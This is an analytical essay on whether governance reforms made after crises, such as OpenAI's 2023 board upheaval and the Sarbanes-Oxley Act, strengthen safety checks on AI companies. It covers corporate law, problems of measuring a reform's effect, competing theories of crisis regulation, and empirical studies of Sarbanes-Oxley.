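# Do Governance Reforms Adopted After Crises Strengthen or Weaken AI Safety Checks?

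## What a safety check is and how to tell whether a reform strengthened it

A safety check on an AI company is a person, body or rule that can delay, change or stop one of the company's decisions on safety grounds. A board of directors, a committee with power over product releases, a regulator or a statute can each serve as one. Companies and legislatures tend to change these checks after a scandal, a market crash, an accident or a fight over who runs the firm. They usually promise stronger oversight, but it is seldom obvious whether the reforms provide it.

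OpenAI is the clearest case. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). (An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to worries about AI safety.) The company then rewrote its oversight, giving a safety committee the explicit power to halt a release. It is unclear whether safety oversight was stronger or weaker afterwards, because the committee's formal power had grown, but everyone at the company had seen the board use its biggest power and have the decision reversed.

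### Boards, duties, and the difference between control and profit

OpenAI is a Delaware company, and Delaware law puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board. The board oversees long-term plans and hires and fires the executives, according to Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*. A board can serve as a safety check because it can fire a chief executive who ignores it.

Directors are fiduciaries, meaning they must act for the benefit of someone else, as the law firm MoFo explains. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the corporation and its stockholders ahead of themselves. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before deciding and to read management's materials critically. Delaware courts enforce the duty of care lightly. Under the "business judgment rule", they will not second-guess a decision that a board without a conflicted majority made carefully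 and in good faith, even if it turned out badly. A board therefore has considerable legal freedom to hold back a lucrative product, and about as much to release it.

It also matters whom the directors serve. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose beneficiaries are "all of humanity", with Delaware's attorney general as their legal representative. Its commercial arm is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. But OpenAI committed to the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025 that directors would consider only the mission on safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, considers this rule crucial, in part because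 it excludes stockholders' financial interests.

A share in a company normally carries a claim on profits and a vote, but the two can be held separately. Rights to vote, appoint directors or veto decisions are control rights, and a holder can have all of them with a minority of the profits. OpenAI's *Our structure* reports that when the restructuring closed, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the for-profit's equity, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. The Foundation alone, however, appoints every director of the for-profit and can replace them at any time. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides control rights among different holders. Its founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while a trust designed to have financially disinterested trustees can appoint four of the seven directors.

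Control rights are a kind of formal authority, which is the power that a document gives to a person or body. Formal authority differs from leverage, the practical ability to make others give way, for example by withholding money or leaving with the staff. In November 2023, employees and investors had leverage over OpenAI's board even though the board held the formal authority.

### Six tests

Because the two can diverge so sharply, reading the documents is only the first of six tests of a safety check.

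1. Formal authority. Does a document give someone the power to say no, and to which decisions? Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.
2. Information. A power to halt is useless to people who learn of the danger after launch. The same terms let the committee's chair attend every meeting of the for-profit's board and receive whatever its directors regularly receive.
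3. Independence. Can the overseers refuse without hurting themselves? The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the agreement, counts only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who do not also sit on the company's board. The Foundation's wealth rests on the company too: its interests there were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).
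4. Staff and money. Somebody has to run the tests, read the results and have the time to argue about them.
5. A record of use. Has the check ever delayed, changed or stopped anything that the company wanted to do? An empty record is ambiguous, since managers who expect a refusal may fix the problem first. Changed plans therefore count as well as vetoes.
6. Resistance to later repeal. How hard is it to undo the check once the alarm has faded? OpenAI must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant governance changes, which is a good deal less than needing consent.

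Other dangerous industries have long known much of this. The IAEA's *Organization, Management and Staffing of the Regulatory Body for Safety* (2018), a guide from the UN's nuclear agency, starts from the principle that a nuclear regulator should be established in law, independent, fully resourced and technically competent.

NASA's safety system met only the first test. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA described to investigators a philosophy under which any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board instead found a "silent safety" system short of resources, personnel, independence and authority. The board concluded, as quoted by the aviation journalist Graham Warwick, that "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone would not keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years. It also expected resistance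 inside NASA to the changes it recommended.

A reform can strengthen a check on one test and weaken it on another. Suppose a company replaces the executives on its safety committee with independent directors, meaning board members who are not employees and have no tie judged to compromise their judgement. The committee becomes more independent, but its new members spend less time at the company and know less about it, a weakness of independent directors that Clark (2005) points out in *Corporate Governance Changes in the Wake of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*. They may end up relying on the people they are supposed to check. OpenAI's 2024 changes carried this risk. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair of the safety committee, which together with the full board could delay a release. The Decoder reported that senior management would brief the committee on safety evaluations.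 The information rights of October 2025 look like a partial fix.

Calling a check "stronger" also requires a baseline. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the final deal a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original proposal and, in the same sentence, inherently contrary to the company's charitable mission. These judgements are compatible because the first compares the deal with a plan that OpenAI dropped, and the second with the purpose for which its founders set it up. Answering the question about November 2023 requires a third comparison, with the position just before the crisis.

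### Why the effects are hard to measure

The six tests describe the check itself. It is harder to tell whether the check makes anyone safer, partly because these reforms follow unusually bad years. The year after an unusually bad one tends to be better with or without a reform, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

The classic example is Connecticut's crackdown on speeding. Traffic accidents killed 324 people there in 1955, a record for the decade, and two days before Christmas the governor, Abraham Ribicoff, announced that every convicted speeder would lose their licence for at least 30 days. Deaths fell to 284 in 1956, and Ribicoff credited the crackdown with saving 40 lives. In *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding*, Campbell and Ross compared that fall with the changes in other years, using a nine-year series. It was less than half the size of the previous year's rise,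 and barely larger than the falls of 1952, 1954 and 1958. The record toll had probably caused the crackdown, and some drop was to be expected even without it.

*Reforms as Experiments* (Campbell, 1969) explains that the same thing happens in pure noise. In any series of numbers that fluctuates at random, the number after the highest so far will on average be lower. Campbell's advice to officials who needed a good result, whether or not it was true, was to "pick the very worst year". He did conclude that the crackdown had some effect, because deaths in Connecticut kept falling for three more years, and faster than in four comparable states. A company that fires and reinstates its chief executive within a week will very likely have a calmer year next, so that calm is poor evidence that its new committee works.

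Reforms also tend to arrive together. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, American companies faced the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, new stock exchange rules, stricter governance ratings and what looked like a tougher tone from Delaware's courts, while share prices were starting to recover. Anyone who credits one of these with a later improvement has to rule out the others. Trouble can also prompt reform, which makes simple comparisons between firms misleading. Clark cites a study by Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black of 934 large American firms between 1985 and 1995. Firms with low profits tended to respond by adding independent directors, and the study found no evidence that this helped. Comparing those firms at a single point in time would have shown independent boards alongside poor results, and a reader might have wrongly blamed the boards.

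The biggest difficulty is that disasters are rare. Suppose a company has a 5% chance of disaster each year. If its reform did nothing, the chance of five years without a disaster is 0.95^5, or 77%. If the reform halved the annual risk to 2.5%, the chance is 0.975^5, or 88%. Five years without a disaster are only about 1.14 times as likely if the reform halved the risk, so an observer who started at even odds between the two possibilities should end up only 53% confident that it did.

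| Quiet years in a row | Chance if the reform did nothing | Chance if it halved the risk | Belief that it worked, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 88% | 53% |
| 10 | 60% | 78% | 56% |
| 20 | 36% | 60% | 63% |
| 50 | 8% | 28% | 79% |

Reaching 95% confidence this way would take about 113 years. A disaster would provide stronger but still limited evidence. The chance of at least one in five years is 23% if the reform has no effect and 12% if it works, so seeing one should lower an observer's confidence that the reform works from 50% to about 34%.

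Surgeons have the same problem when they report an operation with no deaths so far. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend assuming that after *n* cases without the event, where *n* is more than 30, the true risk could still be as high as 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). By this rule, showing that a yearly risk is no more than 2.5% takes 120 company-years without a disaster. Ten companies could supply that in 12 years if their risks were equal, independent and constant. None of those conditions seems safe to assume for AI companies, which build similar systems by similar methods and change them every year.

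A long enough record can settle a disagreement about risk, though people may die in the meantime. The physicist Richard Feynman, investigating the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. Defense Daily's *Shuttle Columbia inquiry offers sobering grist for aviation safety at large* counts two fatal accidents in the fleet's 113 flights. If the managers' estimate had been right for each flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been less than one in a million. Using the engineers' estimate, it was about 31%.

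Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, argued for paying attention to near failures. Rubber seals in the booster rockets had eroded on earlier flights, but officials were reassured because those flights landed safely. Feynman saw the erosion as a warning because nobody had designed the seals to erode. Near misses are also common enough to count. If a company has ten a year and a reform halves that number, it will have about 25 over five years instead of 50, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

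A reform can change how incidents are counted. When Orlando Wilson reorganised Chicago's police, recorded petty thefts rose sharply, which Campbell attributes to police recording more of the complaints they received. An AI company that reports more incidents after a reform may have become more dangerous, or it may just be reporting incidents more honestly.

### What each kind of evidence can show

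Theory is the easiest kind of evidence to produce. By reasoning about incentives, a researcher can identify who would want to weaken a check and when they could, and so where to look. This reasoning cannot establish the size of an effect, and often cannot establish the direction either. Clark, for example, listed three reasons why independent directors should add value and three why they might not.

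An event study measures how share prices moved when news of a reform broke, after subtracting the movement that the wider market would predict. Researchers can use it without waiting years for a disaster. But it measures investors' expectations about their own returns, so a rule that lets a committee hold back a profitable model could push the price down because investors believe the rule will work. The right date to measure from is often unclear because news leaks. The method also needs a share price, which Anthropic did not have until it went public in November 2026.

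The strongest design is usually to compare firms that a law covers with firms that it exempts, before and after the change. This removes the effect of anything that hit both groups, as the comparison with other states did for Connecticut, but it assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Where a law applies only above some size, researchers can compare firms just over the threshold with firms just under it. A sudden jump at the threshold is hard to attribute to anything but the law, but the result holds only for firms near that size, and some firms may stay small on purpose. If a law covers every firm, there is no comparison group, a problem that Clark noted with parts of Sarbanes-Oxley. Such studies also need enough outcomes to count, so they are better suited to audit quality or bank lending than to catastrophes. There are only a handful of leading AI developers,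 each with its own structure, so researchers have few comparable firms to study.

The last kind of evidence is the case report. It is the only kind that examines all six tests directly, because investigators with documents and witnesses can reconstruct who knew what, who could have stopped it, and why they did not. No dataset would have revealed the gap between NASA's briefings and its practice. But governments commission such inquiries after disasters, so the checks that worked go unstudied, and hindsight makes old warnings look clearer than they were. A single case can show how a check failed, but not how often such failures happen. Most of the evidence on AI companies comes from case reports, usually written without an investigator's access to documents and witnesses. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know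 how well a company is governed", because the law makes companies disclose so little.

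## Theories of why crisis reforms succeed or fail

Much of the theory about crisis reforms comes from a dispute among American law professors over two statutes. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened the rules on boards, audits and financial controls after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 tightened the rules on banks and markets after the 2008 financial crisis. Both sides accept that Congress seldom passes major financial laws except after crashes. One side sees this as a reason to distrust the laws, while the other thinks they could never pass in calmer years. Sociologists and bargaining researchers offer separate explanations that concern organisations rather than legislatures, so they apply more directly to a company rewriting its own rules.

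### Haste and ready-made remedies

Roberta Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, accused Congress of passing rules in a panic when the available research suggested that they would not work. Romano, a law professor at Yale, later generalised the charge into an "Iron Law" of financial regulation, which *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* sets out in four steps:

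1. Congress passes major financial laws during crises, when people still know little about what went wrong.
2. It therefore reaches for proposals that are already on the shelf, and these often fit the problem badly.
3. Financial markets keep changing, so any such law will contain mistakes.
4. The mistakes stay, because American checks and balances make a statute hard to revise or repeal.

Romano, in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, explains this haste by assuming that legislators want to win re-election. Acting is easier to explain to anxious voters than waiting for a diagnosis. Ordering an agency to write the rules is even safer politically, since legislators can claim credit if the rules work and blame the agency if they fail. Dodd-Frank called for 400 sets of rules, and agencies had missed 104 deadlines by the law's first anniversary.

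The history of Sarbanes-Oxley supports the charge of haste for at least some provisions. A House committee held its first Enron hearing in December 2001 and the House passed a bill in April 2002, but the Senate did not act until WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July. The president signed the law later that month. Both chambers' bills had only required companies to disclose loans to their executives. Senators then adopted, without debate, a floor amendment that banned such loans.

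Another provision stopped audit firms from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. Arthur Levitt had pursued this idea as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, well before Enron collapsed. Congress held 17 hearings, but only five of the 63 witnesses referred to any data on whether consulting harmed audits. Across all the hearings and debates, members of Congress mentioned only one study of any of the governance rules that Romano examined.

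In *Dodd-Frank* (2011), Stephen Bainbridge, a law professor at UCLA, made the same complaint about the later Dodd-Frank Act. Its governance provisions included advisory shareholder votes on executives' pay and a requirement that only independent directors sit on the committees that set that pay. Bainbridge considered some of these provisions empty symbolism and others harmful. He also argued that crises change who influences company law. States normally make that law, above all Delaware, where lawyers, managers and investors have most of the influence. After a scandal, the decision moves to Washington, where unions, consumer groups and populist critics of big business have more influence.

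Bainbridge drew on Larry Ribstein's *Bubble Laws* (2003), which explains where the anger comes from. While prices rise, investors have little to complain about, watchdogs relax and fraud spreads. When the bubble bursts, people lose money and learn about the fraud at about the same time. Ribstein worried that laws written in anger outlaw useful practices and discourage risk-taking in general.

Stuart Banner's study of British and American securities regulation from 1690 to 1860 found, according to Romano, that new legislation came only after market declines. People had long been suspicious of speculators, and they acted on that suspicion once they had lost money. But many declines produced no new law. For example, Congress did not give the SEC the wider powers it wanted after October 1987, when the US stock market had its largest one-day fall up to then. Romano concludes that financial turmoil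 is necessary but not sufficient for new market regulation.

Panic is therefore an incomplete explanation. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) questions whether it is the main cause of financial laws. In the Niskanen Center's *Can Corporate Scandals Reinvigorate Democracy*, researchers who studied scandals at companies from Goldman Sachs to Samsung describe some that led to reform and others that did not. Peter Conti-Brown, of the Wharton School, surveys financial legislation from 1913 to 2010 and attributes it to coalitions reacting to random shocks rather than to a grand design. He advises reformers to have their ideas ready before the shock arrives.

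That advice suggests a weakness in Romano's argument. An off-the-shelf proposal may fit badly, but experts may also have debated it for years, as they had Levitt's. Romano's premise about ignorance is also open to challenge. Jennifer Taub (2014) points out in *Regulating in the Light* that Dodd-Frank became law about two years after the worst of the 2008 crisis, when more than 100 books on the crisis had already been published. Some details were still missing, but the essential causes, excessive borrowing and dependence on short-term loans, were known.

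According to Bainbridge, Robert Prentice and David Spence (2007), in *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance*, disputed two factual claims at the core of Romano's case: that Congress had done substantial harm by hurrying, and that the research failed to support the four governance rules Romano criticised. Part of the difficulty is deciding which studies are relevant. Romano (2005) notes in *Quack Corporate Governance*, a short version of the argument, that no study had found a link between independent audit committees and company performance. However, an audit committee exists to catch false accounts, so the dozen studies of problems in financial statements are much more relevant than studies of profits. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, conceded that the law had "uneven craftsmanship" but thought it seemed to have improved governance, though definitive data on costs and benefits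 did not yet exist.

Romano's account of how Congress behaved is more persuasive than the inference that the resulting rules were bad. A careless process can still produce good rules, and studies of the law's effects are needed to determine whether this one did.

### Organised opponents and fading attention

In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), the Columbia law professor John Coffee starts from the same history and draws nearly the opposite lesson. He takes his main premise from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action*. A small group whose members each have a lot at stake will out-organise a large group whose members each have a little. A bank that could make millions from a looser rule will hire lobbyists to get it, whereas a depositor has too little to gain from a stricter rule to bother reading the proposal.

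In ordinary times, the industry gets its way. A crisis makes people angry enough that "political entrepreneurs" can organise them and push a law through. Later the anger subsides, but the industry still has its lobbyists. Regulators implement the law half-heartedly and enforce it weakly, and eventually the legislature cuts it back. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve".

Rules that limit risk to the whole financial system are particularly vulnerable to being weakened. Pension funds and unions normally speak up for investors, but they may side with the banks on these rules because curbing risk can also reduce lending and employment. Employees who own shares in an AI company have a similar conflict, since they may care about safety but lose money when a committee holds back a model.

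The theory also helps to explain which reforms last. Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, compares Dodd-Frank, which its opponents cut back within a few years, with the securities and banking laws of the 1930s, which survived largely untouched for about half a century. The crash of 1929 had produced memorable villains whose offences matched the new rules, whereas few voters care about the exact size at which a bank should face closer supervision. Regulators also drafted elaborate limits on bankers' incentive pay under Dodd-Frank, but had adopted none of them by 2018.

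Europe reformed its financial rules less than the United States did immediately after 2008, but it later undid much less of that reform. Coffee suggests Europe's reforms lasted better because no single party or election can control the European Union's lawmaking. In *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, Patashnik and Zelizer count Dodd-Frank among the reforms that became law without securing the political support needed to protect them.

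Romano and Coffee often cite the same events to argue opposite points. Sarbanes-Oxley led to a rule requiring outside auditors to check a company's internal financial controls, which cost far more than the SEC had expected. Coffee cites the rule as evidence that overregulation is corrected quickly, since the audit regulator relaxed it in 2006 and Congress exempted newer companies in 2012. Romano replies that Congress took eight years to exempt only the smallest firms.

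Coffee and Romano also disagree about why a court struck down an SEC rule, issued under Dodd-Frank, that would have helped shareholders nominate directors. Coffee attributes the ruling to the power of the business lobby that brought the case, while Romano attributes it to the SEC's failure to weigh the costs and benefits properly, even after working on the idea for more than a decade.

Such episodes cannot settle the argument, because the two sides disagree about how much regulation would have been right. Brett McDonnell (2013), in *Dampening Financial Regulatory Cycles*, attributes this disagreement to different beliefs about markets. People who think that lightly regulated markets work well and that good rules are very hard to design worry about the laws that follow a crash, while those who think such markets are deeply unstable worry about the loosening of rules during a boom.

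McDonnell argues that American legislators have regulated too loosely during booms and too strictly after crashes, but that the long-run average has been about right. This happens partly because people give too much weight to recent and vivid events, so they forget about crashes during booms and fixate on them afterwards. A good average would be less reassuring in an AI company, where a check could be strict in the quiet months after a scare and lax by the time the company releases its most capable model.

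### The dispute over expiry clauses

Romano proposes that every law passed in a crisis expire after five or six years unless Congress re-enacts it. By then people should know what caused the crisis and what the law has done. Congress might still renew the law without seriously reviewing it, so Romano would also require the law to state the criteria for judging it and to fund a panel of outside experts, who would recommend repeal, revision or renewal. If the congressional committees failed to act on the recommendation, it would go to a floor vote automatically. Until the review, regulators could grant exemptions and try out different rules on a small scale.

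In the late 1970s, 35 states passed "sunset" laws to review their agencies. Romano reports that the reviews improved how agencies worked and closed some of them, though no major ones. Congress also set an expiry date for the futures market regulator it created in 1974, and has kept renewing the agency. Prentice and Spence objected that Romano had no empirical evidence that sunset clauses do more good than harm, and Coffee found this ironic because Romano had criticised Congress for ignoring the evidence. Romano pointed to the states' experience, but acknowledged that research on it is limited and mostly qualitative.

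Coffee's deeper objection is that the industry would have the advantage in a renewal vote, because after five years it would still be interested in the issue when most of the public no longer was. An expiry clause would also let the industry end the reform by blocking its renewal, instead of having to get a repeal through Congress.

A hypothetical example shows how much an expiry clause can matter. Suppose any bill must clear four hurdles, such as a committee, both chambers and the president, and has a 70% chance at each. Its chance of becoming law is 0.7^4, or 24%. A reform would therefore survive 76% of the time if its opponents had to pass a repeal, but only 24% of the time if its supporters had to pass a renewal, even if nobody had changed their mind. Romano's automatic floor vote would remove the committee hurdle and raise the chance of renewal to 34%. A popular law would have a better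 chance of renewal, but an expiry clause would still shift the odds towards its opponents.

One of Romano's two replies is that Coffee contradicts himself by saying that agencies both give in to industry and correct the flaws in hasty laws. These claims are largely compatible, because an industry that lobbies against every costly rule will get rid of some foolish rules along with useful ones.

The better reply is that a public review is harder to capture than an obscure rule-making process, and that business has permanent, well-funded opponents in unions, public pension funds and lawyers who sue companies. That may be true of finance. For AI, it depends on whether safety advocates still have money and are still paying attention five years after a crisis.

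Taub proposes keeping the review and dropping the expiry. The law would stay in force, but Congress would have to hold hearings after some time, and the campaigners who fought for the law would testify alongside the industry. A company can similarly choose whether a safety committee's mandate lapses unless its defenders win a board vote to renew it, or continues until its opponents win a vote to abolish it openly.

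### Visible structures and unchanged work

Romano and Coffee argue mostly about laws and their enforcement. An organisation can also keep a reform formally in force while its staff work much as before. The classic account of this is *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan. They observe that an organisation has to look properly run as well as produce something. Funders, regulators and the public can seldom judge the work, so they look for accepted signs of good management, such as a department, a policy or a committee.

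These structures can get in the way of the work, and following all of them strictly would be slow and expensive. Organisations therefore adopt the structure but connect it only loosely to what employees do each day, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Decoupling survives because people avoid close inspection and trust that their colleagues are competent. Goals also become too vague for anyone to fail them. For example, a hospital counts the patients it treats rather than the ones it cures. All of this can happen without cynicism, and the people on the committee may believe in it completely.

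A crisis makes decoupling, the separation of formal rules from actual practice, more tempting. A company that has just lost outsiders' confidence needs a visible response, but it still faces the same competitors and deadlines. NASA's safety system had this kind of gap between rules and practice before the Columbia accident.

In *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, James Westphal and Edward Zajac (2001) studied companies that announced programmes to buy back their own shares and then did not carry them out. This was more common where top executives had more power over the board. If the same holds for safety reforms, companies are most likely to leave them unimplemented when a chief executive has just won a fight with the directors.

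Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell's *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) describes another kind of gap, in which people carry out a policy faithfully but the policy does little to serve its purpose. A safety committee could read every test result and still miss the danger if the tests measure the wrong thing.

Romano concluded that Sarbanes-Oxley was not mere symbolism. Legislators seeking a symbol would likely have boasted about the governance rules, but they talked far more about longer prison sentences and a new regulator for auditors. The rules were also expensive, and a symbolic rule should cost little. This is decent evidence of what Congress intended but weaker evidence of how the rules affected companies, because a firm can spend a lot of money on paperwork that changes none of its decisions.

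Decoupling's main weakness as a theory is that it can explain too much. Someone who already believes that a committee is for show will read a quiet year as confirmation. The tests of information and record of use are fairer. A structure adopted for show can also become real. *From Ritual to Reality* (Tilcsik, 2010) follows a government agency in a post-communist country where a largely ceremonial policy became actual practice as people who believed in it joined the staff.

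### The rescuers' terms

According to the bargaining account, a reform reflects who had power when the parties wrote it. One premise comes from Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik, who argued in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) that an organisation has to satisfy whoever controls the resources it cannot do without. In a crisis, money or staff may suddenly become the scarcest of these resources, and the people who can provide them gain leverage. Another premise comes from the political scientist Jack Knight, who argued in *Institutions and Social Conflict* (1992) that rules emerge from fights over who gets what and tend to favour the side that would lose less by walking away.

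John Nash's 1950 solution to the bargaining problem shows how quickly the balance can shift. In the simplest case, two sides divide something worth *S*, and would be left with *a* and *b* if the talks failed. Each gets its fallback plus half of what remains after subtracting both fallbacks, so the side with fallback *a* gets *a* + (*S* − *a* − *b*)/2.

Suppose control of a company is worth 100, and the board bargains over it with the investors and staff. Each side has a fallback worth 20 if they fail to agree, and they split the remaining 60 equally, so each gets 50. In a crisis, the board could end up in charge of a company with no money or employees, so its fallback drops to 0. The investors and staff could continue the work somewhere else, which raises their fallback to 60. Splitting the remaining 40 equally now gives the investors and staff 80 and the board 20, even though the board's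 legal powers have not changed.

Such a deal can still produce a safety committee, for instance because the winners give up little by accepting one or because it reassures someone whose approval they need. The bargaining account predicts that the committee will have less power over the decisions the rescuers care about most. Rescuers can include public officials as well as investors. If a company cannot restructure without a state attorney general's approval, that official can demand safety terms as a condition, so the bargaining account does not always predict a weaker check.

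The theory that leverage decides the outcome is vulnerable to hindsight, because it is easy to see who won and conclude that they had the leverage. A fair test has to establish beforehand what each side could withhold and how long the other could last without it. Economists have formal models of when control should pass to investors, but these usually assume a contract that the parties signed before the crisis.

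### Predictions for a safety committee

Romano thinks bad laws last because Congress finds it so hard to repeal anything. This theory applies much less well to companies, because a board can often rewrite a committee's charter in one meeting. A company's reforms, good or bad, should therefore be much easier to undo unless an outsider has to agree.

The accounts also make different predictions about timing, which an observer can check. If Coffee is right, the committee will do real work at first but less once journalists lose interest. Decoupling implies that practice will depart from the charter from the first month. On the bargaining account, publicity matters less than a change in who depends on whom, such as a new source of money or a regulator whose consent the company no longer needs.

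Romano's theory also raises the question of whether a reform addresses the cause of the crisis. The review of OpenAI's crisis concluded that the chief executive and the board fell out because they did not trust each other. If that is right, a committee that approves model releases might be valuable but would not restore that trust.

| Theory | The committee's authority | Its use | Its durability |
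|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made remedy (Romano, Bainbridge) | Broad on paper and similar to existing models, such as the audit committee; a poor match for the cause of the crisis | Busy, but often with matters unrelated to what went wrong | Long if it is in a statute; short in a company, unless outsiders must approve changes |
| Fading attention (Coffee) | Greatest just after the crisis, when opponents cannot resist openly | Real interventions early on, then fewer | Gradual erosion through exemptions, thin budgets and narrower definitions |
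| Decoupling (Meyer and Rowan) | Impressive and well publicised | Regular meetings and reports, with few changed decisions from the start | Long, because the committee barely disturbs daily work |
| Bargaining (Pfeffer and Salancik, Knight) | As far as the rescuers will accept, with limits around the decisions they value most | Effective when someone with leverage backs it | Lasts until the balance of leverage changes, whether or not the public is watching |

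## Studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and whistleblower rules

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is a useful precedent for AI companies because its main parts resemble the safety checks that reformers now want them to have. It put independent directors in charge of the audit committee, made executives certify their company's financial reports, required outside auditors to test internal controls, and created a regulator to inspect those auditors. It also dealt with accounting fraud, which is far more common than a catastrophe caused by AI, so researchers have had many cases to study over more than twenty years.

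### What the Act required

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act mainly to improve audits. According to *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of more than 120 papers, the Act's core goals were to create a regulator for auditors and to make auditors do more to enforce existing laws against theft and fraud by executives. Its other rules supported these goals.

| Requirement | Aim |
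|---|---|
| The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for the firms that audit public companies, inspects them and punishes failures | End the profession's lightly enforced self-regulation |
| Only independent directors sit on the audit committee, which hires and pays the auditor | Stop managers from choosing and paying the firm that checks their work |
| The chief executive and finance chief certify that the company's reports contain no material misstatement | Make it harder for executives to plead ignorance |
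| Managers report on the company's internal controls (its procedures for preventing theft and false accounts), and the auditor gives an opinion on them | Expose weak controls before they lead to fraud |
| Auditors may not sell audit clients services such as bookkeeping, valuation or the design of financial computer systems, and the partner in charge of an audit must change every five years | Remove the temptation to go easy on a lucrative client |

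The PCAOB replaced a part-time board that the audit firms had dominated. It has five full-time members, only two of whom are auditors, and it charges fees to public companies and audit firms instead of asking Congress for a budget each year. By the time of the review it had more than 600 staff and $180 million a year to spend.

Section 404 of the Act, which covers internal controls, was the most expensive and most disputed part. It allowed a company to keep controls that its auditor considered seriously weak, as long as the company disclosed this publicly. Congress was counting on investors and lawsuits to pressure companies to improve their controls.

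The limits on auditors' other work also still allowed them to handle a client's tax returns. Clark suggests this may be justified because auditors had already put effort into learning the client's business. The trade-off between independence and knowledge therefore applies to auditors as well as directors.

### How share prices reacted

Event studies of the Act have reached opposite conclusions. Ivy Zhang (2007) found that American share prices fell around the events leading to its passage, which suggests that investors expected it to cost companies more than it was worth. Vidhi Chhaochharia and Yaniv Grinstein (2007), in *Corporate Governance and Firm Value*, found that companies further from meeting the new rules gained value relative to companies that already met them, although some small non-compliant companies lost value. This suggests that investors expected the rules to improve badly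 governed companies, or at least the large ones.

The two studies partly measured different things. Zhang measured the change in the whole American market, using foreign shares to estimate what would have happened without the Act. Chhaochharia and Grinstein compared American companies with one another. If the Act cost every company 3% of its value, but stricter oversight was worth 2% to companies that had been lax, the lax companies would fall by 1% and the others by 3%. Zhang's method would correctly show a loss for the market, and Chhaochharia and Grinstein's would correctly show that the lax companies gained two percentage points relative to the others.

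Part of the disagreement remains. According to Coates and Srinivasan, Zhang also found larger losses at companies with weaker shareholder rights and at companies that had paid their auditors more for non-audit work. If investors had expected the Act to help badly governed companies most, those companies should have lost less.

Three other event studies found that prices rose. The choice of dates is probably a large part of the problem, because researchers chose different events and made somewhat subjective judgements about whether each had helped or hurt the bill. Christian Leuz checked Zhang's dates and found that unrelated bad news, including news about war with Iraq, had arrived on several of them. Investors in 2002 also had to guess how regulators would apply the Act, and could hardly have foreseen how far regulators and Congress would later relax it.

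Yael Hochberg, Paola Sapienza and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen (2009) compared companies whose insiders lobbied against strict implementation of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act with similar companies that did not lobby. The lobbying companies' shares did better while the Act was passing, and the gain did not reverse afterwards. These companies tended to be large and profitable, with a lot of cash and few growth opportunities, which gives managers the most room to waste shareholders' money. Investors seem to have thought that the managers who opposed the rules most needed supervision.

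### Companies on either side of a threshold

More reliable evidence comes from the SEC's decision to postpone section 404 for companies with a market value below $75 million. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compares companies just above that cutoff with companies just below it.

Coates and Srinivasan report that Iliev's main result was an 86% rise in audit fees for companies that had to comply in 2004. For the average company, the increase was about $528,000 in one year, or 0.4% of its market value of about $135 million. Complying companies also reported more cautiously, with lower accruals. Accruals are accounting entries that make reported profit differ from cash received, and managers can use them to flatter their results. When the SEC gave smaller companies more time to comply, their share prices rose, so investors apparently thought the rule cost these companies more than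 it was worth.

Iliev's numbers apply only to small companies in the first year. Compliance costs rise less than proportionally with company size, so small companies paid the most relative to their value. Some of the first-year expense was the one-off cost of building controls that a 1977 law already required but many companies had neglected. By 2012, companies worth less than $10 billion were paying an average of $350,000 for the auditor's opinion on their controls. Some companies also took steps to keep their market value below $75 million, which weakens the comparison.

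Research on risk-taking shows why a comparison group inside the same country matters. Two studies found that American companies cut investment after 2002 compared with companies in Britain or Canada, as critics of the Act had predicted frightened directors would do. Ana Albuquerque and Julie Zhu (2013) then applied Iliev's method and found that investment fell by a similar amount at small companies that had to comply with section 404 and at those that did not. The decline had also begun in 1999 or earlier. The two earlier studies had therefore measured an American trend that the Act did not cause.

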